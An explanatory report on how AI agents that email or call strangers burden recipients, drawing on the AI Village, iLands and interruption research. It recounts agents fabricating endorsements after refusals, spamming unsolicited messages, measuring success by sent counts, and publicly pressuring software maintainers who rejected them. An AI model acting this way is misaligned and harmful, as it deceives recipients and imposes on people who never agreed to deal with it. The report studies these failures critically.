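# How AI agents should treat the time and attention of people they do not work for

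## Whom do AI agents contact, and who counts as a third party?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or placing phone calls, over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses nearly the same definition, reports that software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls sampled from customers of the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Editing code rarely disturbs a stranger, but the sample also included agents that booked restaurant tables and sent meeting reminders. Consumer products now run such errands for anyone who pays. Dots, the agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Google phones restaurants and shops for people who use its search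 engine.

Many of these errands involve contacting someone who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a receptionist, a tradesman, or a researcher with a public email address. The question of how agents should treat these people's time and attention is fairly new, though much of it came up decades ago with robocalls and spam.

### How an agent comes to send a message

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which is the instructions, tools, memory and checks that connect the text to the world. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the cycle for a group of agents that have worked on the open internet since April 2025. The harness gives the model a prompt containing its situation, a menu of tools, its own notes and the latest events. The model replies in a set format that names one tool and how to use it, such as what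 text to type or where to click. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. The agent sends an email when the model chooses to click "send", and an agent with a calling tool places phone calls through the same cycle.

Sending a message to a stranger is one more step in an agent's loop, and the harness handles it like saving a file unless somebody has built a check for it. But unlike saving a file, sending a message can't be undone. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample of nearly a million to be irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. The share is low partly because coding agents make so many small calls. Anthropic also had a model score groups of actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The low risk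 score is reasonable on a scale based on what happens if something goes wrong, but that scale doesn't count the interruption a reminder causes when it works as intended.

The agents that Binksmith describes condense their notes about every 40 actions and then start afresh, and they lose some details in the process. An agent may stop noting that it has a Twitter account, for example, and never post again. In the same way, it could forget that it wrote to someone last week, or that the person said no. A harness can guard against this by checking a suppression list, a record of people the agent must not contact, before every message it sends.

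Users seldom name the people an agent should contact. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that a single instruction can set off a long chain of dependent actions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in the details of a vague instruction while carefully controlling side effects in the world. Those details include which people the agent will disturb.

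### A leaking roof and twelve roofers

Suppose a homeowner with a leaking roof asks an agent to get quotes for the repair. The agent searches the web and finds twelve roofers within driving distance. Nine invite requests for quotes, through a form or a phone line. Two say on their websites that they take only commercial work. The last has retired, but an old directory still lists his mobile number. The homeowner didn't say how many roofers to try, at what hour, or what to do if they don't answer.

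The homeowner is the principal, the person or organisation whose instructions the agent carries out. The operator is the company that runs the agent and sets its tools and limits. Anyone else the agent affects is a third party, and a third party the agent writes to or calls is a recipient. All twelve roofers may become recipients. A customer who cannot reach a roofer because the agent is using the phone line is also a third party, even though the agent never contacts them.

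One company can fill two of these roles. When Google rings a shop to check the opening hours in Google's own listing, it is both principal and operator. More often, different parties fill the roles. Jenkins and colleagues note that an actor rarely builds or runs an agent alone, since the model, the harness and the add-on tools may each come from a different firm, so a roofer who wants to complain may have trouble finding out whom to contact.

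Model developers draw a similar line between the people an agent works for and everyone else. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and third parties as people whose interests it should give weight to. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. The document counts operators and Anthropic itself as principals, but this report uses "principal" and "operator" as separate terms.

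Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat any instruction that arrives in an email or a document as information, and to act on it only as its principals' guidance suggests. This is a sensible defence against strangers who try to hijack an agent, but it also means that a roofer who says "please don't call again" cannot command the agent to stop. The agent stops only if it gives enough weight to the roofer's interests, or if the operator has set a rule that it must respect refusals.

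### Authorisation is not consent

The homeowner can authorise an agent to contact the roofer, but cannot consent to the contact on the roofer's behalf. Products tend to be thorough about authorisation. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users of dots set the goals and define what the agent may do. Search Engine Journal reports that before Google makes a call, the user has to confirm that it may ring businesses and share the details of the request.

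A business can stop calls from Google Assistant by switching them off in its Google profile or telling the caller "please stop calling my business". This is an opt-out rule, which allows contact until the recipient refuses, whereas an opt-in rule requires the caller to get consent first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) found that the setting allowing these calls was on by default for both old and new businesses, which annoyed some local search specialists.

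Google says that its calls to check business details go only to businesses whose public numbers exist to receive calls from the general public. This is a reasonable justification, because a restaurant that displays its number in the window wants people to call, and it would be odd to require a signed form before anyone asked for a table. But the restaurant published its number when each call took a few minutes of the caller's own time, which limited idle enquiries. Its invitation to the public may not cover as many calls as software can place.

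A person who oversees an agent may not have approved every message it sends. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* discusses an email from an agent that presented itself as a journalist and said a human operator reviewed its decisions about publication. Kgomo points out that this review does not necessarily mean anyone approved the email.

### Four kinds of contact

An agent imposes least on people when it replies to someone who contacted it first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts how a dot that the journalist Casey Newton was trying out turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. Both correspondents had started the exchange, and a prompt answer presumably saved them time. Agents in the AI Village likewise need approval to approach a person, but not to answer someone who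 has approached them. This permission covers only what the person asked about, so a roofer who asks how old the tiles are has not invited messages on other subjects. Nor does someone who posts a remark on a public forum invite a reply from every agent that can read it.

The next kind of contact is through a channel opened for the purpose, such as a shop's booking line or a "request a quote" form. Google uses such channels when it calls businesses for customers to book appointments, ask about waiting times or confirm prices. It says that it limits repeat calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. The channel has to fit the request. Nine of the twelve roofers have opened one for homeowners with leaks. The two commercial firms also have phone lines, but not for this purpose, as an agent could learn from their websites.

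A follow-up is a further message after silence or an incomplete answer, and how welcome it is depends on what came before. If a roofer promised a price by Friday, a short reminder on Monday is ordinary business. If the agent wrote to someone unprompted and heard nothing, a second message is another intrusion, and a phone call after that is escalation, a move to a more intrusive step after silence or refusal. Binksmith notes that agents in the Village often do not read incoming email, so the person may have replied without the agent seeing it.

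Agents also contact strangers who have not invited it. The retired roofer's mobile is one example, and another is an email that Kgomo received from an agent on the platform iLands. The agent criticised the marketing of Kgomo's publishing tool and offered a paid memo on how to improve it. Its message was specific, and it disclosed that it was an AI and said that "no" would be a complete answer. Kgomo asks separately whether the observation is relevant, whether anyone invited the approach, and whether the sender respects a refusal afterwards. In Kgomo's view, relevance earns attention but does not establish permission, so even a good email can leave the last two questions open.

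Unsolicited contact is a message or call that the recipient did not ask for or invite. It includes all cold contact, follow-ups to unanswered cold emails, and calls to a phone line that a business opened for another purpose.

### What changes when the sender is an agent

People have long pestered tradesmen for quotes, and bulk email has been cheap for decades, but tailored messages used to cost more. According to Binksmith, the AI Village costs on the order of $10,000 a month to run more than fifteen agents, each working twenty hours a week. That is less than eight dollars an hour per agent, so an email that takes two minutes would cost about 25 cents, and specialised tools should be able to send one for less.

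At such prices, people make enquiries that they would otherwise have dropped. Pine's *How AI Agents Compare Repair Quotes*, a sales page for agents that phone repair shops in parallel, describes ringing 10, 20 or 30 shops as a chore that most people skip. This is a vendor's claim, but if it is right, many of the calls these agents place would not otherwise have been made. A homeowner who might have phoned three roofers can have an agent phone twelve at once, and at least eleven of them will not get the job.

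Receiving messages has not become easier in the same way. Each contact interrupts the recipient and takes time and effort, including the effort of refusing. Better writing may even increase that effort. Kgomo could dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but people need to evaluate a plausible criticism of their own work before they can dismiss it. Recipients also can no longer take a tailored message as a sign that somebody went to some trouble, which used to be a decent reason to read it.

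Recipients can use agents too, and this has begun to happen. The marketing agency Steady Demand reviewed one of Google's price-checking calls that an AI answered. If this became normal, much of the asymmetry between callers and recipients would go away. But a small roofer who answers his own phone while working would first have to buy and set up an agent to handle calls he did not ask for, and someone would still have to decide what to charge for the repair.

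Agents can also overload the same businesses without knowing it. Say a hailstorm damages two hundred roofs in a town with twelve roofing firms. If every owner phoned three roofers, each firm would take about fifty calls. If every owner has an agent, and the agents run much the same search and call every firm they find, each firm takes two hundred. Each agent calls each firm only once, so no agent's calls look excessive on their own. Google can limit repeat calls for the same information because all of its calls pass through one company, but two hundred agents from a dozen operators have no shared count of the calls each firm has received.

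Last, an agent does not feel embarrassed. A person who has rung five roofers about a small leak starts to feel like a nuisance, and that feeling often prevents a sixth call that no rule forbids. Embarrassment does not reliably restrain people either, as telemarketing shows, but nothing in an agent's loop of prompts and tool calls produces it at all, and agents' judgement about recipients has not reliably made up for its absence. Binksmith reports that the Village's agents often overestimated what their messages were worth to recipients, or did not consider the question. Developers are trying to supply a substitute. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists care among its five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following the relevant social and professional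 norms. But the norms for an agent with twelve roofers to ring are hardly settled, because tradesmen and their customers worked out the existing ones on the assumption that the caller would get tired.

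## What has happened when agents contacted strangers?

Most of the well-documented cases come from the AI Village, an experiment run by the non-profit Sage, and iLands, a commercial platform for agents. In both, people gave agents an open-ended goal and an email account, and the agents concluded that they needed to write to strangers to pursue the goal.

### A benefits tool and a puzzle game

In autumn 2025 the Village's agents had the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents began promoting it to charities by email. When the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle like Wordle, the agents cloned the *New York Times* game Connections and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails, according to AI Village's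 own account, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*

*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) quotes the project's original statement that the agents had sent about 300 emails. The project later corrected this, because the agents had made up most of the addresses and only a few dozen messages reached anyone. The correction cuts the number of people disturbed to perhaps a tenth, but the agents deserve no credit for that, since they tried to send all 300.

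The four Claude models attempted an average of about 75 emails each, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each and OpenAI's o3 sent none. They all worked in the same project, so the task alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The models that sent fewer emails may not have been showing tact, though. AI Village describes Gemini as easily discouraged and liable to give up, which would also keep its email count low.

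Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Different staff members replied to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both refused the request. Opus read its reply correctly. Sonnet reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as evidence that Heifer had reviewed the tool. Heifer had said only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

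The claim grew from one email to the next. Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and at one point that a senior director had tested it. Sonnet also told GiveDirectly, another charity, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, though o3 had done that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and invented one or two more charities that were supposedly about to join. Even Opus, which had understood the rejection it received, eventually told people that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

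Opus's notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet's remark about social proof. The project searched the agents' reasoning for a stated intention to deceive and found none. Its best guess is that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Sonnet's misreading can't be the whole explanation, because the puzzle emails became inaccurate without a similar misreading to start the errors. Within five or ten messages, most of the agents were becoming less accurate. They claimed that healthcare organisations had deployed the game and that teachers used it as a warm-up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers. When one agent made up figures for the number of players, the only reason it gave in its reasoning was that they would demonstrate relevance. Endorsements make a pitch more effective, and nothing in the harness checked whether they were real.

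The agents used the only refusals they received as a sales argument to everyone else, which is worrying for recipients. A person who got a "no" from a charity would usually cross it off the list and might wonder whether the next one would feel the same.

The project published this account on 21 November 2025 as a piece about honesty in language models. Willison thought it missed the point. In his view, agents will obviously make mistakes, and the problem was letting them email strangers without a human reading the messages first. When the Christmas holidays began, the agents had their email accounts and no instruction against sending unsolicited email.

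### "Random acts of kindness"

On 22 December the Village gave its agents a new goal of doing random acts of kindness. According to the timeline on AI Digest, the project's website, they also had to get confirmation that somebody appreciated each act. (A Claude model wrote the summary there, which is labelled as possibly inaccurate.) Within minutes the agents had divided up the work. Claude Opus would thank the maintainers of open-source software, Claude Haiku would thank members of the AI community, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs. By the end of the day Opus had sent eleven thank-you emails and Haiku twenty-four.

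On Christmas Day Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. In the agent's log, which Willison recovered from the data behind the Village's public replay page, the agent reported at 18:37 UTC that it had found Pike's address, using a trick that exposes the email address attached to a code change. In autumn the agents had guessed at addresses and so failed to reach most of the people they tried to email, but this agent had learned to look addresses up.

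The agent's session ended before it could write anything, and the next session ended after it had written only the subject line. By 18:42 it had typed a six-paragraph message, and it noted that it had not yet clicked "send" and that its sent folder held 58 emails. A minute later it declared the act complete, citing as evidence that it had clicked "send", that a "message sent" notice had appeared, and that the folder now held 59 emails, with the new one at the top. It had already thanked two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, within the previous half hour, and it went straight on to look for a fourth recipient.

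The agents called this check "Law M". GPT-5.2 also used it when it thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers. The check made sense in a project where one agent had earlier reported outreach emails that it never sent, but every item on the list concerns the sender's own mailbox. The goal asked for acts that people appreciated, which an agent can learn only by waiting for an answer. The sent count changes at once, so the agent measured its kindness by the number of emails it had sent. GPT-5.2 told the Carpentries that no reply was needed, which was considerate but made the agent less likely to find out whether the note was welcome.

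Pike's inbox showed that the email arrived at 5:43 in the morning. He posted it on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Hawking points out in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Pike was already a sceptical commentator on language models. The agent had researched his career well enough to name the text editors he wrote, but the log that Willison published contains no sign that it considered whether he would want praise from a language model. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", so some people were angry at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

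Other recipients also objected. *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, an anonymous repost of the story, quotes a statement on the project's site that the agents sent hundreds of these emails before people complained that they were spam. The total is believable, since one agent's sent folder had reached 59 emails and the Village had about ten agents. Without being asked, the agents then wrote elaborate documents about consent and built a platform where people could request kindness.

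Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied to Willison that the project had not really dealt with the issue because the agents had not emailed many people until recently. The project had now told the agents, in their prompt and in separate messages, not to send unsolicited email. He conceded that it should probably have done this when they began writing to charities. He said the agents have email accounts because the project wants to see how well they manage real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event.

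Binksmith also thought the emails had wasted very little time, and he admitted the reactions were more negative than the project would have predicted. He is probably right about the time, since anyone can delete a thank-you note in seconds. Pike was instead angry that people had built machines at enormous expense and then had them thank him for striving for simpler software.

Willison at first wondered why the project relied on a prompt instead of switching off the accounts. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could sign up for webmail elsewhere, so it would need the instruction anyway. The Village's agents now also need approval before they contact a person.

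### Agents with a budget to stretch

Unlike the Village staff, who chose each goal, Stanford student Alexander Yue told his agent to decide what it wanted to do. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, Yue wrote a 306-line harness and gave a Claude model memory, web access and a limited credit balance. The agent noticed that its resources were limited, turned to philosophy papers, and emailed three researchers in late February 2026. One was Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who had just published a paper on whether AI models could detect their own lack of consciousness.

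Shevlin was more intrigued than annoyed, and he wrote back, but the agent never read his reply, perhaps because of an error. The other two researchers didn't answer. When Shevlin posted about the email on social media, other agents found the post and emailed him more questions. Yue took most of a month to come forward, and until then Shevlin had no way of knowing who was responsible. He expects such messages to become normal and says he may need his own agent to filter them.

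Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces two more emails of this kind. In one, an agent wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 under three rules: it must not borrow its operator's identity, must not forge documents or get around identity checks, and must never claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. These rules are sensible, but they all concern deception, and none limits whom the agent may disturb or how often. The agent set up its own mail server, much as Willison had foreseen, and wrote to Schneier about the obstacles it had met. It asked him for nothing, and it is unclear how the email was meant to help it earn the money.

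### iLands

iLands made a product out of agents with budgets. Its users create agents with names, portraits and memories, and the agents pay for their own running costs in tokens, an internal currency. Smith (2026) reproduces a post in which the founder, Kaixin Tang, explains the scheme. A thousand tokens represent about one dollar of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day on average, so without income it lasts between two and six weeks. At zero it enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. Tang wrote that the platform had more than 27,000 agents, 173 of them in Deep Rest, and that the company was covering much of the cost itself. The goal, according to Tang, was to give agents a real chance to develop, without stressing them.

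Agents can sell services to one another, but Codega (2026), in *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, suspects that they had run out of buyers, because anyone who can create an agent has little reason to pay somebody else's. That left people outside this market as possible customers. Kgomo notes that, according to iLands' documentation, agents can have email addresses, research the public web and contact people, subject to their permissions.

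By September 2026, the agents' emails were reaching journalists, lawyers and academics. An agent called Leo Ashford wrote to Ernie Smith to correct a myth about the origin of the "404" error that Smith repeats on his website, and then offered its services as a researcher. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith's own account, reports over a dozen such pitches in three days, at around $25 a job. The agents were trying to sell Smith, a freelancer, the kind of research he does for a living.

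*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails over six weeks. An agent named Yun wrote that it had gone 26 days without an order and that its shrinking token budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture resembled a child. The wording suggests that Yun would die without the money, which is hard to reconcile with Tang's description of Deep Rest as a recoverable state.

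These counts are rough. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), written by an iLands agent, objects that Smith's article gives half a dozen emails in two days in one place and over a dozen in three days in another. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods. But both come from one annoyed man's count of his own inbox, and nobody outside the company can say how many emails the agents sent in total.

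Jeff Sebo, who works on bioethics at New York University, has reported the most emails of any recipient. He told the news site 404 Media that he counted roughly 40 from iLands agents in the week after 9 September (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and welfare. Most asked for a donation or paid work, while a few only asked him questions.

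This could have happened even if each agent sent Sebo only one polite, relevant message. On a platform with 27,000 agents, only about one in 700 would have to pick the same professor, and an agent looking for someone who might care about its welfare is quite likely to find him. The roofers faced the same problem after the hailstorm, but their callers came from a dozen operators. Smith's pitches all came from iLands' own email domain, so the company was well placed to notice when dozens of its agents wrote to one person.

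### How one iLands agent handled refusals

Codega also followed the public diary of an agent called Valdris. On 11 September Valdris asked Rascal, a news site about tabletop games, to announce a five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure that Valdris was selling for 2,500 tokens, or about $2.50. Codega read the adventure and found it unusable because it never describes the magic mushrooms that players are supposed to pick and contains none of the statistics needed to run the characters and monsters.

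The next day Valdris read the submission guidelines of another site, EN World, saw that it did not accept AI-generated work, and did not write to it. Yun told Futurism that it had also skipped an outlet with such a policy. So these agents could respect a published refusal. Rascal also had a policy against AI work, but Codega does not mention Valdris checking for one before writing to the site.

On 16 September a member of Rascal's staff replied to Valdris and restated the policy. They didn't realise that Valdris was an agent, having missed or forgotten the disclosure in the original email. Valdris recorded that Rascal had said no, which was a much better response than Sonnet's to Heifer, but this protected Rascal only from Valdris. iLands was still considering controls that work across agents, so another agent on the platform would have had to find out for itself that Rascal had said no.

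### What iLands did about it

Tang apologised to Sebo on X. Tang wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was just as real. By mid-September the emails carried an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that it could also stop all email from iLands. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, a way to stop contact, and a check for several agents writing to the same person. Any of these would have helped Sebo more than the link alone, because a recipient can use the link only after the first email arrives.

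There is no particular reason to doubt that iLands never told its agents to email strangers. But it charged them for every action, let their balances run down and gave them email, and a language model in that position can decide to email strangers without being told to. Tang seems to have accepted some responsibility for this, since favour_ilands quotes another line from the apology: "Agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox."

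The publicity does not seem to have hurt the platform. On its website, iLands counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October, nearly three times the number Tang had given in September. The same page features twenty agents, at least two of them because of an email to a stranger. Pip wrote to Shevlin looking for work and got a paid commission. Zack Addy wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter, and Addy became the first agent with verified earnings in dollars.

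These cases show that some recipients welcome such emails, or at least find them interesting enough to pay for. They are weak evidence about the typical recipient, because a company picks its success stories and leaves out the emails that went unanswered. Featuring them also advertises cold email to anyone setting up a new agent. The page does praise one agent, a songwriter called Rob, for opening a public storefront instead of approaching people. Another, favour_ilands, now tells readers that it writes only where people come looking.

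### Phone calls

Agents' emails are easier to document than their calls, because a journalist can copy an email into an article, but a receptionist who talked to a machine usually has only their memory of the call. But AI callers drew criticism years before these emails did. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, its system for phoning businesses, by playing recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant in which the caller did not say it was a machine. After the criticism, Google promised that the system would identify itself.

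The complaint in 2019 was that Google had switched the calls on for businesses by default, without their consent. Google did let them refuse, whereas iLands added its unsubscribe link only after its agents had annoyed people.

AI Village recounts that o3 insisted it had a phone and told the other agents they could rely on it to call venues for an event. The venues were spared because o3 had no phone. Most of the charities were likewise spared by an agent's mistake about what it could do.

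### Pressure after a refusal

In February 2026, an agent published an article attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, after he turned down its code contribution. The article claimed that he was insecure. When another maintainer explained the project's policies on contributions, the agent called a truce, but then published another post about how discrimination in open-source software had made it feel bad. All this happened within two weeks of the agent creating its GitHub profile, according to SAS's *A New Frontier for AI Agents*.

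Nobody can be sure that the agent acted alone. SAS points out that a human may have been more involved, and that people who build such agents often define their personality and rules in a file. SAS did not know what the file said in this case. Telling an agent to stand up for itself would be a different failure from an agent attacking someone publicly without such prompting. The distinction makes little difference to the maintainer, who could not delete an article on someone else's site as he could have deleted an email.

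During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, another agent pressured the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. The institute described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Maintainers are especially exposed to this kind of pressure because their projects depend on contributions from strangers, so they can't stop reading what strangers send, and they often have to say no in public.

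## What does a message or call cost the person who receives it?

The attention cost of a message or call is the time, interruption and effort it takes from its recipient. Adam Binksmith was probably right that Rob Pike could have deleted the AI Village's thank-you note in seconds, but deleting a message is only part of that cost. The recipient notices the message, reads it, decides what to do, answers or refuses, and then returns to what they were doing. Researchers have measured some of these steps fairly well and others hardly at all. Most of their experiments involve supervisors, colleagues or other people, so applying the results to agents takes some guesswork.

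### Noticing, reading and deciding

A notification can disturb someone who never looks at it. Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015), in *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, gave people a monotonous computer task that required constant attention, and called or texted some of them partway through. Those people made more additional errors than people whose phones stayed quiet, even though they did not pick up. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, compare notifications to somebody shouting next to you. An email that arrives silently doesn't interrupt anyone this way, but the sender doesn't know whether the recipient's phone will buzz.

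How long a message takes to read depends on the message. Obvious spam takes a few seconds at most. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) cites an estimate that employees spend more than two hours a day reading and answering over 100 emails. That averages a little over a minute per email, across everything from newsletters to questions that need a long reply.

A tailored message from a stranger probably falls somewhere in between, because the recipient has to work out what it is. In *Laying it on thick* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan reports seeing many more emails that seem to come from a prompt asking an AI to find 500 people and write each of them a customised promotion. Sloan complains that these emails are written to connect the project to the recipient's own work, often to obscure parts of it, but does not object to cold emails that are sincerely personal or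 sincerely impersonal. That makes sense in terms of time, since a reader can classify either of those kinds quickly but has to read some way into a fake personal letter before recognising it.

Kgomo also found a tailored pitch hard to dismiss quickly. Its price, page count and deadline, Kgomo adds, made it seem like a small, manageable purchase instead of an open-ended sales conversation. These are two recipients' impressions, and a proper study would time people as they sort tailored and generic messages. The calculations below assume 30 seconds for a tailored email, which is a guess.

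### Getting back to work

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on interrupted work. Forty-eight people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager who had just come back from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of twelve emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. In one batch the supervisor asked about personnel, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

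People worked faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, they took about 20 and a half minutes per batch, compared with nearly 23 without interruptions. They made no more mistakes and were just as polite, though they wrote slightly less. But their average stress rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. They also reported more effort and time pressure. Measuring only the time spent on the task would miss this strain and make interruptions look beneficial.

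In this experiment, questions about personnel, which were relevant to the participants' work, disrupted it as much as irrelevant questions about hot dogs. Relevance can still make a message more useful. Phone calls and instant messages also had similar effects, but only because participants had to respond to both immediately. Outside a laboratory, people can leave a written message until they have finished what they are doing.

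Mark and colleagues interrupted people for only about 20 minutes at a time, and they could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions or become increasingly stressed over longer periods. A supervisor's questions are also harder to dismiss than a stranger's.

Popular articles often cite Mark for the figure of 23 minutes to get back to a task after an interruption. It comes from Mark's observations of office workers, not from this experiment. The workers tended to do other work before they returned to the original task, so the figure does not mean that each interruption wastes 23 minutes. For email, Giurge and Bohns cite a 2003 study by Jackson and colleagues in which employees took 64 seconds on average to resume work after dealing with new messages, which is still much longer than it takes to delete a thank-you note.

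Senders cause only some interruptions. Mark observed that employees spent only 11 minutes on a project before something interrupted them, according to an account quoted by Poynter (2005). Mark also found that people are as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted by someone else, according to Gallup. Someone who was about to check their email anyway loses little when one more message is waiting.

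Interruptions disrupt other tasks more than they disrupt answering emails. In a 2010 experiment, 110 undergraduates assembled a jigsaw puzzle, and those who weren't interrupted were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. The difference between one interruption and several was not significant, which suggests that much of the delay came from the first. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people carried out steps in a fixed order. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and those of about four and a half seconds tripled it. A roofer interrupted halfway through measuring a roof is probably more likely to lose their place too.

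So the cost of a contact depends heavily on what the recipient is doing when it arrives, and an agent usually can't see that.

### Answering and refusing

Recipients also tend to overestimate how quickly senders expect a reply. Giurge and Bohns ran eight preregistered studies with 4,004 participants. In one, they asked 739 working adults in Spain to think of non-urgent emails they had either received from colleagues or sent to them outside working hours. On a 7-point scale of how quickly the sender expected an answer, recipients averaged 3.64 and senders 2.63. The gap appeared in all eight studies and was of medium size.

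A short note can close the gap between recipients and senders. In the last study, participants imagined an evening email that the instructions described as non-urgent. Without a note, recipients scored 3.82 and senders 2.89. When the email ended by saying that the matter was not urgent and could wait, the scores were 2.97 and 2.82, and the difference was not significant. Recipients had already read in the instructions that the email was not urgent, so it seems to matter that the sender says so. An agent can easily add such a sentence, as GPT-5.2 did when it told the Carpentries that no reply was needed.

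The evidence on stress is weaker. In one study, recipients rated a non-urgent email slightly more stressful than senders predicted (2.71 compared with 2.35 on a 7-point scale), but in the next study the difference was not significant. Most participants only imagined the emails, and all the emails came from colleagues. People probably feel less obliged to answer a stranger's agent quickly, or at all.

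Refusing a request is itself a burden, and people who make requests tend to overlook it. Flynn and Lake (2008) had participants predict how many strangers they would have to approach to get a favour, such as filling in a questionnaire. The participants then made the requests and got far fewer refusals than they expected. Flynn and Lake's explanation is that the person asking thinks about how much trouble the favour would be, while the person being asked also thinks about how awkward it would be to say no.

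How much a request imposes on the person who receives it depends heavily on the channel. Roghanizad and Bohns (2017), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 people ask 450 strangers to complete a short survey, using the same words by email or face to face. Requests made in person were 34 times as effective, although the two groups of askers had been about equally confident beforehand. Some of the gap must come from people not trusting or not opening the emails, but an email is also much easier to ignore than a person standing in front of you.

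A phone call is somewhere in between. The roofer has to say something or hang up, and many people find hanging up rude. They may feel freer to hang up once they know the caller is a machine, but how much freer is an open question. If a call gets more answers than an email, part of the reason may be that people found it harder to refuse, so an operator should be careful about treating an answer as a sign that the call was welcome.

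### What spam costs everyone else

Each unwanted message costs little, but the total is large. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. By these estimates, spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in.

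The revenue figure comes from research by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. The best-known case is *Spamalytics*, a 2008 CCIED project that got inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The researchers altered the instructions passing through machines they controlled so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites, where they could count visits and attempted purchases. About 347 million advertisements for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, or 0.08 per million messages. The revenue would have been about $8 per million. The researchers warned against applying these rates to other campaigns.

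The cost estimate is less certain, because it depends on how long people take to delete spam. A draft of the paper, discussed on the economics blog Digitopoly, assumed five seconds per message at a wage of $25 an hour. This gave $14 billion a year in lost time, which implies that about 400 billion spam emails got past the filters. Anti-spam technology added an estimated $6.5 billion. An informal survey in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) suggested that people take more like one second, which would reduce the lost time to $2.8 billion. The ratio would then fall from about 100 to 1 to about 46 to 1, which is still terrible.

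Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) object to treating all of this as waste. They regard non-deceptive commercial spam as a form of advertising and argue that some people want to receive it. The pharmacy's buyers partly support them. But with one buyer per 12.5 million messages, each buyer would have had to benefit enormously to make up for the time everyone else lost.

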